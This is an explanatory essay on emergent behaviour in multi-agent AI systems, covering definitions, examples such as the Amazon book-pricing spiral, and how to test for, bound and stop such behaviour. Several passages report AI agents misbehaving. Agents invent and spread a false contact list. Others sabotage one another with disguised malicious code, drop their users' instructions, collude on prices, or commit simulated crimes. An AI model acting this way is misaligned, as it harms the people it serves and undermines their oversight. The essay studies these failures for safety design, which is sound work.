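# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems as a design risk: testing, limits, attribution and interruption

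## Multi-agent systems and the terms used here

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. An agent here is software that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. Trading programs on a stock exchange are agents, and so are the collision-avoidance computers of two aircraft on converging courses. In most systems built in 2026, the agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text, with tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service.

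A group of agents can behave in ways that no member does when run alone and that nobody planned or approved. This is usually called emergent behaviour. Much of it depends on choices people make when building the system, such as which agents can write to which, what each may spend and who can switch them off. To that extent, it is a design risk that builders can assess and reduce before use.

Anyone who runs a multi-agent system faces three questions. Can they foresee what the agents will do together and keep it within limits? When something goes wrong, can they trace it to the agents that caused it and to a person or organisation responsible for it? Can they stop the running system in time and leave things in an acceptable state? Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. For example, a firm with complete logs may still be too slow to stop the system.

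### The loop of a language-model agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add ordinary software that runs it repeatedly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned from the research organisation Gradient Institute, divides each round into three steps. First, the model plans by writing out how to make progress on the task. Next, it acts by producing text that names a tool and what to do with it. Then it observes the outcome, which is added as text to its context, the text that the model has in view at that moment. The rounds continue until the task is done.

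An agent asked to find the date of a conference works in a loop. In the first round, the model writes a search query, and the surrounding software runs it and returns a list of pages. In the second, the model picks a page to open. If that page describes last year's event, the third round won't go the way anyone would have scripted it. The loop is meant to let each step depend on earlier results, which is also why nobody can list an agent's steps in advance. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* contrasts a chatbot, which answers and waits for its user, with an agent, which also responds to the outcomes of its own actions.

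Reid and colleagues divide the software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the loop, translating the model's text into actions and the results back into text. It may contain approval checkpoints, where the loop pauses until a person approves. The scaffold supplies the particular tools, files, web access and memory.

Permissions are also set outside the model. An agent reaches a company's systems through an account, and the company's access-management software controls what that account may open, change or buy. Reid and colleagues advise companies to give each agent its own identity in that software rather than an employee's login. An engineer can therefore restrain an agent without changing the model, by removing a tool, revoking a permission or stopping the loop.

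### Two agents in an office

Reid and colleagues give a small example that illustrates most of the terms. A contractor on a short job writes to the company's assistant, an agent that takes IT tickets, leave requests and bookings. The contractor needs to fly to Sydney next week for a conference and stay two nights in a hotel near the venue. The assistant can look up the dates and the venue on the web. It then passes the request to a second agent, which makes the bookings. Passing a task, a result or a request from one agent to another is a *handoff*.

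In one version of the story, the handoff is a plain English sentence that repeats the contractor's request accurately but leaves out the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps by assuming that the contractor, like most people who travel on company business, is an executive leaving from head office. The transaction goes through, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. In the other version, the handoff is a form with fields for both details. The booking agent finds them empty, so it stops and sends a question back.

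Neither agent was clearly at fault in the first version, since the assistant's message was true and the booking agent's defaults are usually right. The mistake arose from how the two agents interacted, so testing either one alone could easily miss it. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does not treat a set of individually safe agents as a guarantee of a safe system.

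Agents can affect each other through shared state as well as through messages. Shared state includes files, calendars or databases that several agents read and write. If the assistant enters a wrong date in the office calendar, the booking agent can pick it up days later without any message passing between them. Reid and colleagues describe a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event. One of them, running OpenAI's model o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another in chat, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching, although people repeatedly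 told them that there was no list.

Agents can also affect one another by competing for a resource. Suppose the company pays for a fixed number of queries per day to an outside fare-search service, and each agent queries as often as is useful for its own task. By noon the allowance is gone and every agent stalls, including those that made few queries. This can happen even if the agents never communicate and have no information that the others exist.

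Larger jobs use a hierarchy of agents. Suppose twelve people are going to Sydney, and the booking agent starts one new agent to find flights and another to find rooms. The booking agent is then an *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns work to others, and the new agents are its *sub-agents*. The sub-agents may run on the same model with nearly the same instructions, but they count as two agents because each has its own context and its own sequence of actions.

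The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. In this office, it could be the contractor, who asked for the trip, or the company, which pays for it and set the rules under which the booking agent may spend money. When several agents work in sequence, each must pass on the authority with the task, and a sub-agent that buys a ticket may be three handoffs away from anyone who could have approved the purchase.

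The *execution trace* is the ordered record of the agents' messages, tool calls and results. For the misdirected contractor, it would contain the original request, the web searches, the plain-English handoff, the call to the airline's system and the confirmation. A reader could see that no departure airport appears before the booking, which places the error at the handoff. The assistant's context holds only part of this record and the booking agent's context holds the rest, so someone must arrange in advance to log both and combine them.

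### Who can trace and who can stop: three settings

In the discussion so far, one company has owned everything. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum common rules that bind any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and controls the medium through which the agents interact. It can require complete logging, give every running copy of an agent its own identifier, and shut down any or all of them. The remaining obstacles are engineering problems and the limits of human attention. Records are scattered across many contexts, agents act faster than reviewers can read, and sub-agents can keep running after their orchestrator has stopped unless the stop order reaches them too.

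*Federated governance* applies when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under rules that all of them accept. For example, the booking agent might negotiate with a hotel chain's sales agent on a marketplace that both firms have joined. Each firm can log and stop its own agent, and the marketplace can suspend either agent or pause all trading. But neither firm can read the other's records, so to reconstruct the whole sequence of events they need a shared identity scheme and a log that no participant can alter without the others knowing.

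Stopping an agent is also less effective here, because one side cannot undo a deal that the other has already acted on. In a constructed example from Reid and colleagues, a principal mistakenly authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to \$20,000, notices the mistake during several days of negotiation, and lowers the limit to \$10,000. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The principal can then only turn to the marketplace's dispute process. Cases with agents on both sides are still rare in practice. Pactum's software, for instance, negotiates with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

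*Open environments* have no common authority. If the booking agent writes to a small hotel it found on the web, the reply may come from a person or from an agent whose owner is unknown. The company can record its own side of the exchange and switch off its own agent, but it cannot halt the other party and may be unable to find out who that party is. Reid and colleagues consider it safest to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary. A company can then confine its agent to a narrow set of harmless actions, or it can join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation, which they describe as largely immature.

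The borders between these settings are less firm than the scheme suggests. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the second or third setting by choosing to operate there. But they also warn that a company may build a service agent for human customers and then find that some customers send their own agents. The company did not choose this setting, but it now has less control over the system because customers have connected agents it does not govern.

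### How common these systems are in late 2026

Estimates of how many organisations use multi-agent systems depend heavily on what is counted. In the survey behind KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 18% of organisations orchestrated several agents across workflows, up from 9% the quarter before. The survey ran from late April to late May and covered 204 executives at US organisations with revenue of at least \$1 billion. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that about 15% of the 501 executives in a Deloitte survey described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents.

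Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and startups around the middle of 2026, found less orchestration than KPMG did. Organisations had many agents but seldom connected them by design. When one agent passed a query to another, it was usually a single handoff, with only one agent active at a time. Coding tools were the main exception, since they already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. An executive could reasonably call a single handoff orchestration, which may explain part of the gap. KPMG also sells advice on such projects, so 18% is probably a high estimate for large US firms.

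Single agents are much more common. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of large organisations are scaling up agents of some kind, up from 27% a year earlier. But as Reid and colleagues point out, agents that work for different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and code. By the definition used here, those agents form a multi-agent system, even if nobody meant to build one.

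The largest systems run inside AI companies. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to reach goals together. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous mathematical problem.

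Whether running that many agents is worth the cost is unsettled. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 improved most when going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In the usual economic formula, the rate of progress grows as the number of workers raised to an exponent. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that exponent at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which means doubling the agents speeds up the work by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. But a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley reports that, on a few benchmarks, teams reached scores that single agents did not reach even with ample time. If Anthropic's and Ord's results hold more widely, about ten agents will be enough for most purposes, and developers will pay for hundreds or thousands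 mainly when they need results quickly.

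## What emergent behaviour is, and the case for treating it as a design risk

Engineers can test whether a system's behaviour is emergent by checking whether any agent shows it when run alone. Surprise, which people often use as the test, is too loose for engineering because what surprises one observer may be obvious to another. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, add that nobody can deduce or explain emergent behaviour from the individual components.

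This leaves some cases open. Philosophers and safety engineers have each tried to define emergent behaviour more exactly, but their definitions classify at least one well-known failure differently.

### Weak and strong emergence

The most influential philosophical definition of emergence comes from Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). Bedau considers a system of small parts and a rule that fixes how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means running the rule step by step. Bedau means this as a fact about the system and not about human ignorance, since even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps.

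His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each living or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some patterns are easy to work out, such as a two-by-two block of living cells, which never changes. But the R pentomino, which starts with only five living cells, spreads irregularly for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run the game.

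*Strong emergence* would require the whole to have a power over its parts that does not come from the parts and their arrangement. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little scientific use for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes weak emergence, which is compatible with physicalism, from strong emergence, which is not. Physicalism is the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena make up and determine everything in nature.

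Software engineers can leave strong emergence aside, because whatever a group of agents does comes from its programs, models and messages and from outside events. Bedau also counts chance events as outside conditions, so a language model's random choice of words fits this account. With a complete record of these, an engineer could in principle replay the episode.

Philosophers still argue over the details of weak emergence. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the large-scale state must be compressible as well as need a simulation to derive. A state is compressible if some description of it is shorter than a full list of what every part is doing. This condition would rule out mere disorder, which can be just as hard to derive.

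### When every agent does its job and the system fails

Bedau's definition sorts behaviour by how hard it is to derive, whether or not anyone wants it. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a definition built for safety. They write $\pi_i$ for the behaviour of agent $i$, $\pi$ for the joint behaviour of all $N$ agents, and $\mathcal{F}$ for a test that comes out true when behaviour meets the specification. A property is emergent when

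$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N).$$

A system's behaviour is emergent when the verdict on the whole system differs from the verdict one would get by checking each agent and requiring all of them to pass. A team that succeeds although its members fail individually is therefore also emergent. For safety, Altmann and colleagues use a narrower definition. The designer has a true global specification in mind but cannot give it to the agents directly, because each has only local information, so the designer writes a local specification for each agent. Harmful emergence occurs when the agents together satisfy all the local specifications but violate the global one.

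Designers can lose part of what they want when they split the global goal into local ones. They may lose more when they program or train an agent that meets its local goal only most of the time. Altmann and colleagues trace emergence to the first loss. The second happens in nearly all software development, including systems with a single agent.

One of Altmann and colleagues' test cases is a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. An agent in each room has to reach a target in the other. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target. Its inputs include its own position and its target's, but nothing about the other agent. The agents were trained separately and then put together, as might happen in a factory that buys robots from two vendors. Both took the shortest route, which would have been ideal for an agent on its own. They reached the doorway at the same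 moment and blocked each other until the program stopped the run at 30 steps.

Altmann and colleagues fixed the problem by giving one agent an extra target to visit first, which added two steps to its route. The agents then arrived at different times, and both reached their targets in an average of 13 steps. This is a toy problem, and a designer who had thought briefly about the doorway would have foreseen the trouble. Only six of ten training attempts produced usable agents. But the example shows that the fault lay in the local specifications, which left out the other agent.

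### The \$23.7 million book

A real case from 2011 is almost as simple. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon's \$23,698,655.93 book about flies*, reports that a researcher in his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at \$35.54. The cheaper of the two new copies, from a seller called profnath, cost \$1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged \$23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* lists the other, from a seller called bordeebook, at \$2,198,177.95.

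Eisen watched the page over the following days and worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If $B_t$ is bordeebook's price after $t$ daily cycles, then

$$B_{t+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times B_t \approx 1.2684\,B_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B_t \approx B_0 \times 1.2684^{\,t}.$$

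The product of the two multipliers is about 1.27, so the price rises by about 27% in every cycle. Starting from \$2,198,177.95, two cycles give \$3,536,675, and Eisen recorded \$3,536,675.57. Ten cycles give \$23.70 million, which matches the peak of \$23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each rule made some commercial sense by itself. By Eisen's account, profnath probably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut other sellers. He suspects that bordeebook did not have the book. Because it had an excellent customer rating, it could list the book at a markup and, if anyone ordered it, buy profnath's copy and send that on. If the other seller's price had stayed fixed, either rule would have set one sensible price and stopped, so the price rose to \$23.7 million only because both rules were running.

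Altmann and colleagues' definition fits this case well. Both programs did what their owners had set them to do, yet neither owner could sell a book at that price. Bedau's strict definition does not fit, because anyone who knows the two multipliers can calculate the price on any future day with one formula, without running a simulation. That is a reason not to rely on his definition alone in safety work, since it would leave out the failures that are easiest to foresee and prevent.

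Bringing the product of the multipliers down to 1 or less would have stopped the rise. With profnath's rule unchanged, bordeebook would have had to cut its markup from 27% to about 0.17%. With bordeebook's rule unchanged, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%. Neither seller would have liked that, and a product below 1 drives the price down towards zero. Undercutting by a fixed amount would not have been enough either. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a *Financial Times* account of third-party software that let sellers keep their prices, for example, \$1 below their rivals'. Paired with bordeebook's markup, that rule makes the price grow from any starting point above about \$4.70.

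Lowering the price by hand helps only for a while. On 19 April profnath's price fell to \$106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to \$134.97, again 1.27059 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath's rule had also been running, the price would have passed its old peak within 51 days.

A cap works better. Suppose profnath's program charges 0.9983 times the rival's price or \$200, whichever is lower. Its price can then never exceed \$200, whatever rule bordeebook uses, and bordeebook's existing rule can never produce more than \$254.12. Eisen remarks that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices, and this would have been one. The owner of profnath could have added it without knowing bordeebook's multiplier, or even that bordeebook used a program.

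### Errors, plans and collusion

Running the agents separately and then together shows whether a failure comes from one agent or from their interaction. A program that misplaces a decimal point will do so whatever the other sellers charge, so a test of that program alone can find the fault. Either Amazon rule would have passed such a test, so the failure came from their interaction, even though the cap sits inside one seller's program.

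A planned division of labour can look emergent on a literal reading. If a booking agent has one sub-agent for flights and another for hotel rooms, neither arranges a whole trip. But someone specified the trip as the goal and assigned the parts, so the local and global specifications agree. A second test case from Altmann and colleagues shows the difference. Two agents had to collect five coins, and both went for the same coin first. One got there sooner and took all five in 20 steps, while the other followed and collected nothing. This result was an unintended effect of how the agents interacted. The designers had wanted the agents to divide the coins, and after a change to how the agents chose their targets, one took two and the other three.

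Collusion is harder to classify because it can be planned or emergent. If two companies instruct their pricing agents to keep prices high, the agents are carrying out a plan, so the collusion isn't emergent, though it may be illegal. Agents can also end up keeping prices high without any instruction or agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Darius and colleagues include it among the emergent patterns they expect in an electricity market with trading agents. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming anything about what the agents intend. In that sense, tacit collusion is a kind of emergent behaviour, and it is unusual because it benefits the agents' owners. The Amazon spiral benefited neither seller, which may be why one of them eventually stopped it, but sellers who profit from tacit collusion don't have that reason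 to stop.

### A false belief in the AI Village

In the AI Village, four agents spent four days searching for a contact list that had never existed. This case is less clear-cut because it began with a single agent's error. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agent running o3 habitually filled gaps with plausible made-up data and later treated the data as real. A good test of o3 alone could have found this habit.

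It took several agents to spread the error. AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them into their memories, the notes each agent carries from one session to the next. One of them tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of its fellow agents and the help desk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes a staff member trying to correct a similar belief, about lost responses to a sign-up form. He told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the responses and that they had all then recorded them.

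Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such beliefs are hard to remove. Within a session, an agent can check a claim against its log of actions. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given. The agents' tendency to agree with each other may also contribute. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the false belief to every agent. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports research by Zou in which groups of agents sought a compromise even when all of them knew which member was the expert.

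The four days of searching are weaker evidence of emergence than they seem, because an agent can hold on to a false belief for a long time without much help from others. Another agent in the Village, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was clicking in the wrong places. Interaction was clearly needed, though, for agents that had not made the mistake to act on it, and for each one's notes then to seem to confirm the others'. To separate the effect of interaction from a single agent's persistence, someone would have to plant the same false note in the memory of an agent working alone and see how long it searched. Tekofsky reports no such experiment for the list and describes the Village's results as existence proofs.

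Altmann and colleagues' definition does not settle the matter either, because o3 failed its own local specification when it invented the list. It seems best to treat the case as a single agent's error that interaction made much worse, which is how Reid and colleagues regard many of the failures in their framework. The distinction matters in practice because the error and the interaction can be addressed separately. A developer can make o3 less likely to invent information, or the Village can require agents to check a claim before they save it. The Village eventually removed o3 instead.

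### Behaviour that training encouraged

Training complicates the definition further. Altmann and colleagues trained their doorway agents with rewards that encouraged every step leading to the deadlock, though no reward was given for blocking a doorway. The deadlock still counts as emergent because it came from putting two agents with these trained habits in the same building.

When developers train agents to work as a group, as OpenAI does with some of its models, they intend the agents to divide tasks among themselves. If the agents divide up a task that nobody approved, the developers intended the cooperation but not that use of it. Calling the whole episode emergent would suggest that the developers had no part in it.

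Developers also don't always intend the habits that training produces. Tekofsky lists several in the Village, such as OpenAI's agents abandoning their goals to work on spreadsheets, and considers it clear that the companies did not want them. The label matters less for assessing risk than it might seem, because people made the choices behind a group's behaviour, and could have made others, whether the behaviour comes from training or from how the builders connected the agents.

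### Four premises

That thought is the core of the case for treating emergent behaviour as a design risk. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some harms arise only from interaction between agents.
2. Someone chooses the conditions that produce these harms.
3. Builders can identify enough of the conditions beforehand.
4. Changing the conditions lowers the risk at a bearable cost.

If all four hold for a system, its builders can reasonably be expected to deal with emergent failures before the system is used, as they would with any other hazard. They may not all hold for every system, so the argument has to be made separately for each one.

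The doorway and the book are good evidence for the first premise. The remedy for such harms often goes into a single agent, but finding the defect can require considering the agents together. A rule that sets a price 27% above a rival's is a defect only when the rival's price depends on one's own, so nobody could find that defect, or know that it needed a remedy, by looking at one agent alone. This answers the sceptic who blames each harm on a badly made part, because the Amazon programs lacked a limit and the doorway agents could not see each other, and who concludes that better agents would be enough and leave no separate subject to study. Reid and colleagues conclude that the system of interacting agents is what needs governing, because its failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents.

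The second premise holds most clearly when one organisation builds everything. It is weaker in the Amazon case, where one person chose profnath's rule, another chose bordeebook's, and Amazon let sellers change prices automatically, but nobody chose the combination. In an open environment, nobody designs the whole system.

The best reply is that participants still have some control when a system has no designer. Each participant chooses what its own agent may do, and profnath's cap shows that one participant's choice can sometimes contain the harm for both. This supports only part of the premise, because it shows that each participant can limit its own exposure but not that anyone can remove the risk for the whole population. Reid and colleagues accept that some risks fall to no existing actor. "Design risk" is the wrong name for those risks unless a government or a standards body takes on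 the designer's role.

Bedau's work supplies the most serious objection to the third premise. The behaviour of some systems can be discovered only by running them. This has been proved for the Game of Life, which can imitate any computer program, so no general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle down. Groups of language-model agents are even harder to predict in practice, because no one has a short rule for what each agent will do next, and the websites and people they deal with are also part of the system.

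The objection is right about prediction, but safety often requires only a bound on what a system can do. A Game of Life pattern on a board of 60 by 60 cells can never have more than 3,600 living cells, even if nobody can predict what it will look like after a million steps. The step limit in the doorway experiment is a similar bound. It didn't help the agents through the door, but it kept any deadlock from lasting longer than 30 steps, whatever the cause. A company can similarly limit what its agents spend or how long they run without knowing what they will try.

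Builders then have to identify conditions rather than outcomes. Reid and colleagues call a condition that makes failure more likely a *risk factor*, and an organisation can have one and still deploy successfully. Two programs setting prices from each other, with no limit on either, is a risk factor that anyone with access to both rules could have noted in advance. Experience with similar systems also helps. Bedau points out that although a given pattern's future may be underivable, one can run many random patterns and measure how often an outcome occurs. Altmann and colleagues similarly tested 20 random layouts of coins, and 15 produced the unwanted behaviour. The premise is only as strong as the evidence that such tests work for language-model agents.

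Bounds restrict only the quantities that someone thought to restrict. A spending limit would not have stopped the AI Village agents' search for the contact list, because the search took time but no money. A time limit would have ended the search but left the false belief in the agents' memories. Builders who rely on bounds therefore still need a fair idea of which harms are possible, even if they can't predict which will occur.

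The objection to the fourth premise is that constraints also remove useful emergence. In an AI Village contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced in the group chat which games they were beating. Others copied those choices, and Tekofsky reports that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers reran the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it had tried. Agents had also spread the contact list by believing one another, so closing the chat would have removed the good effect along with the bad. Reid and colleagues see a similar trade-off in companies, where tight restrictions make agents easier to control but less able to solve problems.

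A well-chosen limit can sacrifice much less than a ban. Profnath's cap would have left the two sellers free to compete at any price up to \$200, and the doorway agents gave up two steps to escape a permanent deadlock. The loss is harder to judge for language-model agents. Tekofsky mentions a few trials in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals and typically did about as well as the whole group. If that is common, many companies could restrict contact between their agents and lose very little. Where agents get most of their useful results by interacting, companies would need a narrower constraint, such as letting agents share claims freely but save only those they have checked. This sounds promising, but someone would have to measure how much it slows the agents down.

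## Finding emergent behaviour by testing before deployment

Builders can reduce a risk before use only if they can find the conditions that produce it. The obvious way to find these conditions is to run the agents together before anyone depends on them. Reid and colleagues say their own controls depend on closing several gaps in method, including multi-agent evaluation. Such testing is difficult because rare failures take a great many runs to find and because a test only partly resembles real use.

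### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

When engineers test one agent on its own, they write the messages and fill the shared files that would otherwise come from other agents. A passing result applies only to those inputs. Once other agents write the messages, the agent receives inputs that no tester chose, and its replies change what it receives next.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares single agents with groups of four on decisions such as hiring or buying property. Each decision had two options. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while individual agents held the facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. When a single agent had all the facts, it chose correctly almost every time. When four agents discussed the choice and voted, groups running Claude Mythos 5 picked the better option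 in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models did so in only 17–36%. With 400 episodes per model, the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The models could evidently weigh the facts, so the groups must have failed to share them or to believe the member who had them.

Behaviour that is harmless in one agent can also overload a resource that many agents share. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

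Groups may also have abilities that their members lack, so testing one agent can understate what the group could do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that carried out an attack using exploits other agents had shared on a message board. It's unclear how large this effect usually is. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part alone. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the group also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Inside those directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, though, so the separate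 agents' results were a poor guide to what the group would find.

### How many runs are enough

A system of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which a team could test one by one. The evaluation that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents by METR's count, and 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Some failures occur only among three or more agents, and even ten agents form 120 groups of three.

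Rare failures are a separate problem, even in a small system. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs on average and that the runs are independent. The probability that 100 runs all come out clean, meaning without the failure, is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905,$$

so a team that stops after 100 runs will miss the failure about 90% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs enough clean runs that a system with that rate would produce such a streak at most 5% of the time:

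$$0.999^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

Statisticians shorten this to the rule of three, which puts the failure rate below about $3/n$ after $n$ clean runs. After 100 clean runs, the rate could therefore still be about 3%. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same 1-in-1,000 claim.

Asking a chatbot one question about 3,000 times would be cheap. But an episode in one of Anthropic's experiments lasted four hours and used three agents and four virtual machines, so 3,000 episodes would take 12,000 hours. Running a 15-day simulation 3,000 times would take 123 years. Teams can run many copies at once, but they still have to pay for every copy, and someone has to read the results.

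The formula also assumes that one run doesn't affect the next. Agents that keep memories or share files break this assumption. If a false entry in a company's calendar misleads a booking agent on Monday, it may do so again on Tuesday. Three thousand bookings made by agents with one shared memory can therefore amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent runs. To get independent runs, a tester has to wipe the memory between runs, but then the test can't find failures that take weeks to build up.

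### Simulation

Builders simulate a system by copying it and replacing the outside services with imitations, such as an airline site that sells no real tickets, so nobody loses money during the test. They write a scenario, decide in advance what counts as failure, and run the scenario repeatedly. Then they change one condition and run it again. Anthropic used this method on a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Marketplace operators could learn from such a game that banning private messages wouldn't be enough to prevent collusion.

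In the most informative of its experiments here, Anthropic gave agents conflicting tasks. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. Anthropic told each copy to port the same Python program, on a fourth machine, but gave each a different target language. The agents did not know about one another at first. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

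Any of the three orders would have been an ordinary coding task for an agent working alone. When the agents were put together, they soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and this happened with every model tested. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. In most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, often after the agents had cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human.

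The 98% figure depends on how Anthropic classified the episodes. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent shut the others out and later reversed this, which Anthropic counted as a truce. A company whose accounts had been locked for an hour might well count it as a failure. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers then dropped their users' instructions. This was peaceful, but none of the three users had approved letting the agents choose whose instructions to follow.

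Anthropic designed this test after seeing similar behaviour in real use. The test is therefore good evidence that simulation can reproduce a known problem, measure how often it occurs and compare models, but weaker evidence that simulation can find problems nobody has seen. Still, a company could recognise from a system's design that contradictory orders combined with full control of a shared machine are a risk factor, and 120 episodes were more than enough to show how often these models fought.

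### Emergence World

Some failures may take weeks to develop, and Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that short tests miss them. They describe a simulated town built to run for a long time, with more than 40 places, live news and weather, and over 120 tools. Agents keep diaries and records of their relationships, can pass proposals with 70% of the vote, and must earn energy to survive.

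For a study released in May 2026, the startup Emergence AI set up five towns with ten agents each. The towns had the same roles, starting conditions and rules, and differed only in the models used. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. *Emergence World*, the company's own report, gives these results.

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive at the end |
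| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All ten dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town ended after about 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Crime levelled off once seven agents had died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising when the run stopped |

Crime totals alone can mislead. The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, and both averaged about 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost as few crimes as Claude's, but they all died within a week because they failed to do what survival required. A tester who counted only crimes would have come close to passing that town.

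The most important result for testing is that agents running Claude committed crimes, including theft and intimidation, in the mixed town but none in the Claude-only town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on its population. If so, even when a whole system passes a test, the result can't be assumed to hold for a system with different agents. This conclusion fits Anthropic's finding that models fail in groups at decisions they get right alone. However, the result doesn't show whether the Claude agents copied their neighbours or responded to threats and shortages that did not arise in the Claude-only town.

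The evidence is thin for claims this broad. Emergence AI says it ran each town "several times" but does not give a number, and its figures come from one representative run. It says the general pattern held across runs, and it makes no causal claim about the models. It also gave agents tools for forbidden acts, including arson, so the counts measure how well agents obey a written rule when they are able to break it.

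The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Verdict, a business news site, the company builds agents and orchestration systems for other companies, and its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the study to argue that safeguards inside models will never be enough. He wants to add a layer of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its specification. Engineers have applied this method to aircraft collision avoidance. Five towns with one reported run each don't establish that "no amount" of training would be enough, though Nitta may be right.

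### Trials that grow in stages

In a staged trial, builders start with a few agents that have limited permissions, and add more of either only when each stage has gone well. A company might start with two booking agents that can draft bookings but not pay. It could then allow ten agents to spend up to \$500 each with a person's approval, and later drop the approval requirement. It should set the standard for advancing before each stage begins, or it will be tempted to excuse poor results. Increasing the number of agents and their permissions separately also makes it easier to tell which change caused a new problem.

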